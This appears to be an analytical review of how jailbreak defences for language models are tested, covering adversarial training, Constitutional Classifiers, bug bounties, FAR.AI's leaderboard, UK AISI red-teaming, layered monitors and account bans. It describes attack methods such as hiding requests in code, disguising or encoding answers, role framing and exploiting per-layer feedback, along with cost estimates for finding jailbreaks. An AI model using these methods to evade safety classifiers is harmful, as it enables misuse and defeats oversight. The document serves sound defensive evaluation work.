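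A model can do well on such tasks by refusing whenever it sees a word like "password". Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, the model's helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 77% to 61%.

The 127 workers then attacked the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor, which was a second copy of the model that checked each answer for violations.

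| System | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training clearly made the model harder to attack. Workers made more attempts per task against the trained model but succeeded only about a third as often, so a lack of effort can't explain the difference. The monitor's benefit is less certain. Workers succeeded in 19 of 268 tasks with it and 31 of 265 without it, a gap that could be due to chance.

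There were only 19 types of task, so the success rate per task must largely reflect how often individual workers succeeded, not how many types at least one worker could break. Most combinations of system and task type were assigned to 17 workers. If each worker had an independent 11.7% chance of success, at least one of the 17 would succeed 88% of the time, or 71% of the time if the chance were 7.1%. The true figures are probably lower because some types of task are harder than others, but a crowd could evidently break many tasks that most of its members could not. The defence would look much weaker if one success by anyone were enough, as in the result of Nasr and colleagues.

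Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker against the finished model. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout training, though the monitor slowed the climb. The human results are therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve.

After the training, scores on science and mathematics questions stayed about the same, but the share of chat answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%. The tasks were deliberately simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a banned word. This made scoring reliable, but success on them is only indirect evidence about requests for dangerous knowledge.

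### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to restrict access to dangerous knowledge. The system leaves the main model unchanged and adds guard classifiers that look for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules, written in ordinary language, for what content is allowed. For example, the rules allow explanations of high school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

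Sharma and colleagues generated training examples from the constitution. A language model without safety training wrote requests for each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Other programs translated and reworded these examples and combined them with known jailbreak techniques, and an automated attacker wrote new ones. The researchers also added many harmless requests to reduce false alarms. To cover a new danger, a developer can change the constitution and generate new examples.

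They trained two classifiers on this data. One reads the user's request before the model answers. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. After each token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. By the end of training, its estimate after token $t$ is

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \leq t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

where $z_\tau$ is the classifier's raw score after token $\tau$, and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. Taking the maximum means that the estimate can rise but never fall. This matches how the system works in practice, because once it has stopped an answer it does not start it again.

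### The first bounty

Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. The bounty lasted two months, according to Anthropic's announcement. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, here meaning a single method that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten questions about weapons. The top reward was $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine answered more than six in that much detail. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

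The best reports mostly exploited the scoring. Some participants replaced dangerous terms with vaguer ones, so that the model gave general laboratory advice that happened to contain the expected keywords. Others got it to write very long answers that earned points by covering a lot of material. Sharma and colleagues judged many of these answers to be much less useful than their scores suggested.

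One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, which is reasonable for a study of classifiers. An attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed, though, so such errors are a good reason to test the complete system as well as its parts.

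Participants found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, but the prototype they attacked would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. This is the main weakness of the evidence, because a product that refused so much could not have been sold. The paper's much lower figure, an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, comes from a later version with different rules, which the participants never attacked. Sharma and colleagues tested that version with a collection of automatically assembled jailbreaks, and it cut their success rate from 86% to under 5%.

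Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, arguing that one that worked on only some questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because they were mainly concerned about people without expertise, who would need reliable and detailed help with many steps.

If an attacker needs detailed answers for ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use the same 60% in a somewhat more forgiving model. The 0.6% figure assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one chance at each. A persistent attacker could try again or switch to another jailbreak, and an expert might need help with only one step. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for attackers who already know most of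 what they need.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic then opened a separate demonstration to the public, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and drew 339 active participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. The result differed from that of the bounty. The system held for five days before people began to get through, and four participants eventually passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

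The demonstration shows that "no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours" was a finding about one prototype and one group of people. It does not contradict the bounty's result, because the two had different rules, questions and participants. Anyone who cites the bounty as evidence for the method should also mention the demonstration.

### The 2026 successor

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported on four versions of the system. The first was an updated form of the original design, with one classifier for requests and another for answers. Attackers had got past it by scattering a request through harmless material, such as computer code, and by having the model disguise its answer. The disguises worked because the second classifier checked the answer without the request.

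The second version replaced both classifiers with one that read the answer together with the request. This made disguises easier to recognise but cost about 50% more to run, because a larger model had to check every answer.

The third version used less compute by splitting the work into two stages. A small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one, which makes the final decision. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because it never refuses a request itself.

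The fourth version uses a probe for the first stage. The probe calculates a weighted sum of internal values that the main model has already computed, using learned weights. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores. The combination works better than either part alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

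HackerOne participants attacked all four versions. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Reported hours to discovery | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost relative to the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 27 on average, for the four attacks that answered all eight questions | 0.073% | 100% |
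| One classifier for both | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 100, for the one attack that answered all eight | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 33 on average, for all high-risk attacks | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 30, for the only high-risk attack | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final version uses less than a twentieth of the computing power of the first, a saving that insiders can easily verify. It also refuses fewer requests than the first version, but slightly more than the second and third.

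The improvement in security is harder to establish because so few attacks succeeded. If the final version had been as vulnerable as the third, about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities would have been expected in 198,000 queries, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. If it had been as vulnerable as the first, that chance would have been about 12%. The three newer versions together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. Some improvement over the first version is therefore likely, but the ranking of the three newer versions is uncertain.

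The hours can't be compared directly either, because some cover only attacks that answered all eight questions and others cover all high-risk attacks. They are also the participants' own estimates.

Anthropic changed the rules between versions as well. For the last two versions, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with scoring guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones. Better guidance should have helped the attackers, while lower pay for partial success may have led some to stop reporting it. The versions also protected different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Cunningham and colleagues believe that the classifiers matter much more than the underlying model.

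On the first two versions, participants found methods that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. No one in the bounty managed this on the third and final version. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Outside testers have since also had success against these classifiers with an automated attack.

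### What hours without a break can show

Suppose people find universal jailbreaks for a system at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that they find none in $T$ hours is

$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

This probability falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is about $3/T$, so a test with no breaks can rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. After 3,000 hours without a break, the limit is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The final version of the successor withstood an estimated 1,736 hours, which gives a limit of one per 580 hours. One person working full time would reach 580 hours in less than four months, which is not much effort for a well-funded group.

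Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours spent on the first bounty from usage logs, which they calibrated against 69 participants' reports of their own time. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from about 3,200 to 7,400. Participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the true number lower.

A more serious problem is that hours worked by different people can't be counted as if one person had worked them all. If 183 people shared 4,720 hours equally, each spent about 26 hours, and much of that time would have gone on learning the same basic facts about the system. An attack that takes one expert 200 hours of building on earlier discoveries might never appear in such a test, however many people took part. The universal jailbreak for the second version reportedly took 100 hours, and the experts who broke the third version outside the bounty had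 both time and tools.

Contests can also make a system look weaker than it would be in use. Participants may have free access, know the scoring rules, get feedback that a real attacker would lack, and keep trying after attempts that would get a customer suspended. If nobody breaks the system, the result is most useful as evidence that casual attackers are unlikely to succeed quickly, and is much weaker evidence about experts who can spend months on one target.

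### When developers test their own products

Anthropic and OpenAI designed the defences, wrote the rules of the tests and reported the results themselves. They chose the questions, the standard for success, the participants and the version to test. Any of these choices can favour the defence without being dishonest. For example, a company that counts only universal jailbreaks can truthfully report that nobody found one, even if participants extracted a lot of harmful information.

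Both companies published results that count against them. Sharma and colleagues disclosed the 44% refusal rate and the programming error, and Guo and colleagues showed that a trained attacker kept improving. But readers depend on each company for details. The footnote about the third version of Anthropic's system omits what an outsider would most want to know, which is how many experts broke it, how long they took, and how good the answers were.

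Developers have some advantages as testers. They can give participants information and access that no outsider could get, and they can fix a flaw as soon as someone finds it. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defences by hand before publishing, since the designer is often best placed to see the weak points.

Researchers who attack other people's defences also have a bias. Nasr and colleagues set out to show that published defences had been poorly tested, so each successful attack supported their argument. This matters less than a developer's bias, because anyone can rerun an attack to confirm that it works, but there is no similar way to confirm that no attack exists.

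The agent contest separated these roles better than the others. Participants did not know which company's model they were attacking, and the UK and US government AI safety institutes coordinated the judging. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and human experts from the institutes reviewed appeals. AI companies helped sponsor the contest but did not decide whether attacks on their own models had succeeded.

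## Independent tests of deployed models

In the summer of 2026, two outside groups tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got seemingly contradictory results. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, tried 1,500 jailbreaks and found none that worked across a whole domain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found jailbreaks of that kind in every round of its testing. OpenAI's guard classifiers and other safeguards were in place for both groups' tests, but the groups used different attacks and had different access.

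### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from four companies in two rounds, in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July. They started with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques include wrapping a request in a story or document, giving the model a role, encoding the text, and following up on the model's first answer. Developers often patch their models against widely circulated prompts, so FAR.AI usually wrote its own version of each technique instead of copying it.

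The techniques have over 100 million possible combinations. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together from techniques that tend to work. The red-teamer did not tune these 500 to any particular model, and no combination changed in response to a model's replies.

The testers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on only eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half went on to 24 more requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

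| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none. The red-teamer's experience made a large difference on the weaker models. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Many of the 448 jailbreaks share techniques, so they represent fewer than 448 separate flaws. The expert combinations also did best in the domains where the random ones did well, which suggests that they exploited the same weaknesses more effectively.

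The test settings don't explain the gap between companies. In the first stage, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium level of reasoning, while Grok and Gemini ran at their highest. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have helped Grok and Gemini.

Errors by the automated judge probably don't explain it either, though they affect the totals. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the judge counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

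The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% and fail the test. This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5. It can't be the full explanation, because ten expert combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

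The judge's miss rate on Claude and GPT models is unknown because the 200 answers that people checked from those models included no real successes. On cyber requests, though, the judge missed only 11% of successes on the other models, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks on those requests either.

### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI also estimated the usage charges an attacker with its tools would pay to find one universal jailbreak by random search. Timm and colleagues divided their spending on each model by the number of jailbreaks they found, which gives about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for the other two models, so they calculated a lower bound of about $14,200.

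The lower bound assumes a careful attacker who tests each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half work, and tests the rest on 103 requests in total. The expected cost is roughly

$$c \times (8 + 95s) \times \frac{1}{u} \times r$$

where $c$ is the price of one request, $s$ is the share of combinations that pass the first check, and $u$ is the share that turn out to be universal jailbreaks. The last factor, $r$, is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and higher if they are near-copies of one another. Suppose a request costs five cents, 10% of combinations pass the first check, one in 100 is universal, and $r$ is 1. The attacker should then expect to spend about $88.

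If none of $n$ combinations works, $u$ could still be as high as about $3/n$, by the same reasoning that applies to hours of red-teaming without a successful attack. After 1,000 failed combinations, the rate of universal jailbreaks could still be as high as about one in 330 combinations, and the lower bound is the cost of finding one at that rate.

FAR.AI describes the gap between the strongest and weakest models as more than a hundredfold, but this compares an average with a lower bound from a different calculation. Under the careful-attacker calculation, finding a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These figures exclude biology, where the search found no universal jailbreak for either model. The gap is therefore at least 69-fold for Grok and at least 24-fold for Gemini. These differences are still large, and the ranking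 stayed the same when Timm and colleagues changed the assumptions.

The bound is the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is more secure. It also applies only to random search through FAR.AI's collection, and someone with a better method might spend much less. On the other hand, the calculation doesn't include the cost of replacing suspended accounts.

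FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), goes further than the technical report. It puts the cost of a jailbreak in Grok's cyber domain at $24 and says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. But $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and the technical report found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

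### Why FAR.AI calls the test a floor

Timm and colleagues use these attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date protection, so that no known or easily found version of the attacks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

FAR.AI calls the standard a floor because it leaves out the strongest attacks. It excludes any method that keeps revising an attack in response to the target's behaviour, such as the searches that Nasr and colleagues ran, because these would have cost too much across so many combinations and requests. The tests used ordinary chat messages, not agents with tools. Nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct, although the judge required them to be specific and relevant.

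A model that fails the standard has a clear problem, because other companies already block the same attacks with publicly described methods. A pass shows only that a model resists fairly easy attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. That would be reasonable as long as they didn't treat a pass as proof of security.

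FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release, but its July results do not cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.7. Another ranking suggests that such results go out of date quickly. In July, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a security score of 93.08 and Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25. Grok 4.7 scored 93.31 in a later edition of the company's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*.

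The two editions may not be fully comparable, since Claude Sonnet 5's score also rose, to 98.00. Still, xAI may have closed much of the gap on F5's test. This does not show whether Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's test, which uses different attacks and scoring.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

UK AISI has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. To test safeguards, it has expert red-teamers look for universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, its researcher Davies said that the time needed to find one had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months, though the experts still broke every system they tested.

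The time also depended on the subject. Davies reported five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that developers had focused their protection on biology. More capable models were not much harder to break, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

The Decoder reported that the experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks with agents. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the institute did not verify the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, so the two groups' results differ on at least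 two models.

The institute's lists of posts include none on GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, so the public evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the model in July. The card states that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and did not seem to make the model less capable.

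OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. The finding is more credible because OpenAI is reporting a weakness in its own product. OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks there were, exactly how long each took, or what share of requests each had to work on to be counted.

In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated evolutionary search that got past the guard classifiers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 after several hundred thousand queries to each.

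Some of the institute's attack tests do not measure safeguards. According to OpenAI, the institute ran the company's models with their cyber classifiers switched off, to see what the models could do, in cyber tests that led to an incident on the public internet. Such tests show how much harm a model could do without protection, but not how hard that protection is to bypass.

### How both results can be true

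The outside groups that tested GPT-5.6 Sol had very different levels of access to it. The table includes METR, a research organisation that measured the model's abilities but did not test its safeguards.

| Tester | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Ordinary paid access, with text replies only | No universal jailbreak among 1,500 fixed combinations |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | The safety monitor's reasoning and immediate verdicts from the classifiers | OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch |
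| UK AI Security Institute | The monitor's reasoning, immediate classifier verdicts and the exact wording of the policies | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| METR | A version described as "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning | A capability test only |

The most important difference is probably that the institute's experts could revise their attacks, while FAR.AI's combinations stayed the same whatever the model replied.

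The institute's experts also had far better feedback than a real attacker would. They could see which classifier had blocked a request and read the monitor's reasons, so they could work on one layer at a time. Separate feedback on each layer can make the search for a successful attack much shorter, just as separate feedback on each bit shortens the search for a hidden string.

The two groups also tested the system at different times. FAR.AI ran its tests just after launch, when OpenAI had already tried to block the jailbreaks the institute had reported. Those jailbreaks might have failed in FAR.AI's tests even if the institute's experts could still easily find new ones.

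Together, the results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol resists ready-made attacks, but that experts with inside information can break its cyber safeguards within hours. The results don't show how long the same experts would need without that information.

OpenAI gave outsiders this access to help them find weaknesses that OpenAI could then fix. The access makes the test more demanding, but the public depends on OpenAI for the results. Other outside testers have worked under similar restrictions. METR (2026) signed a confidentiality agreement for its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

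FAR.AI controlled what it published but could not see why an attack had failed. It is also not a complete outsider. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that it tests unreleased models for many developers. It also showed companies the full leaderboard report before publication so that they could correct factual errors and improve their security.

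### Whether layered checks work

Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of protection: training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring the model's internal activity, and reading its reasoning. For example, someone who gets a model to encode its answer may fool a filter that reads only the answer, while the model's reasoning still shows what it is doing.

OpenAI describes a similar system for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fast classifier looks for conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which decides whether to block the answer. Another set of classifiers monitors the main model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect a possible problem, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has finished.

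The best evidence that these layers help comes from OpenAI, which compared results with the layers on and off. It used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the attacker succeeded on 10.0%.

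The outer layers therefore stopped about 88% of an attack that the model's own training did little to stop. After further fixes the success rate fell to zero, which shows only that OpenAI had blocked this particular attack. The 83.0% also shows that this jailbreak did not reduce the model's ability, unlike the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI's tests of the model without its outer safeguards support the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, and it gave safe answers to 94.3% of a difficult set of severe biology requests, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. If the deployed system is now harder to break, the improvement probably comes from the outer safeguards.

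Adding extra layers of defence helps less if they all miss the same things. OpenAI tested its monitor on difficult examples and measured what share of the harmful ones the monitor caught.

| Domain | Caught from the request | Caught from the answer | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the two checks made independent mistakes, and the system acted whenever either one flagged an example, it would catch about 99% of the biology examples and 95% of the cybersecurity ones. The actual cybersecurity figure is less than one percentage point above that of the answer check alone. OpenAI doesn't explain exactly how it combined the results, but the two checks seem to miss mostly the same cybersecurity examples. This fits with the institute finding its universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain.

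The figures for the monitor don't include how often it blocks harmless requests. OpenAI says its new cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones, and that they can hinder legitimate users. Without a false-alarm rate, it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from better detection and how much from a stricter setting.

FAR.AI's results also fit the case for layered defences, since the two companies whose models withstood the attacks have each spent more than a year developing them. This evidence is weaker than OpenAI's comparison because the four companies' models differ in many other ways. Still, the progress seems to have impressed people who once had doubts. The host of The Cognitive Revolution says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview about the leaderboard, that Gleave had until recently been fairly pessimistic about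 building effective defences against misuse.

OpenAI tested its next model, GPT-6 Astra, against the jailbreaks found in earlier testing and against new automated attacks.

### Watching accounts over time

If a guard checks each conversation separately, an attacker gets a fresh chance with each new one. A developer can also look for patterns across many requests, and restrict or ban accounts that keep triggering alarms. Someone searching for a jailbreak usually fails many times first, and those failures may reveal the attack before it succeeds.

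Suppose an automated search needs 500,000 queries, the guard blocks half of them, and the developer suspends an account after 100 blocked requests. The attacker would need about 2,500 accounts. That might be manageable if accounts were free to open, but it would be much harder if each one needed a different payment card or identity document.

Account monitoring is less effective when jailbreaks are easy to find. About one in 16 of FAR.AI's random combinations was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Testing 16 combinations on eight requests in each of the five domains takes 640 requests, so an attacker might succeed before a slow review detected the search. Someone who buys a working jailbreak wouldn't need to search.

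A monitor can still catch an attacker who already has a jailbreak. OpenAI says that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If a jailbreak evades the monitor 95% of the time, it will trigger about ten alarms in a task of 200 exchanges. A system that checks each message separately would block those ten and allow the other 190, but one that links messages together could stop the whole task.

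OpenAI uses both methods. Accounts that reach a certain risk level get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, limit its access to biology or cyber capabilities, or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company.

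OpenAI gives no figures on how well this works, such as how quickly it catches attackers or how many come back with new accounts. The closest evidence is from Jain and colleagues' simulated battles, in which attackers won less often against a defender that remembered earlier rounds. But that defender was a language model, not a company's review team, so the result doesn't show how well bans work in practice.

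Bans also have drawbacks. Security professionals ask many of the same questions as attackers, and OpenAI acknowledges that its account enforcement is imprecise and may flag valuable defensive work. It therefore offers wider access to people and organisations that prove who they are, while still monitoring what they do. A ban applies only at the company that issues it, so someone banned for attacking GPT-5.6 Sol could switch to a weaker commercial model, or to a downloadable one that no developer can monitor.

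Strict enforcement could also discourage independent testing. Gleave points out that looking for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that the legal protection for people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. An independent researcher's account may look just like an attacker's, so developers who rely on bans need a way to approve outside testers in advance.
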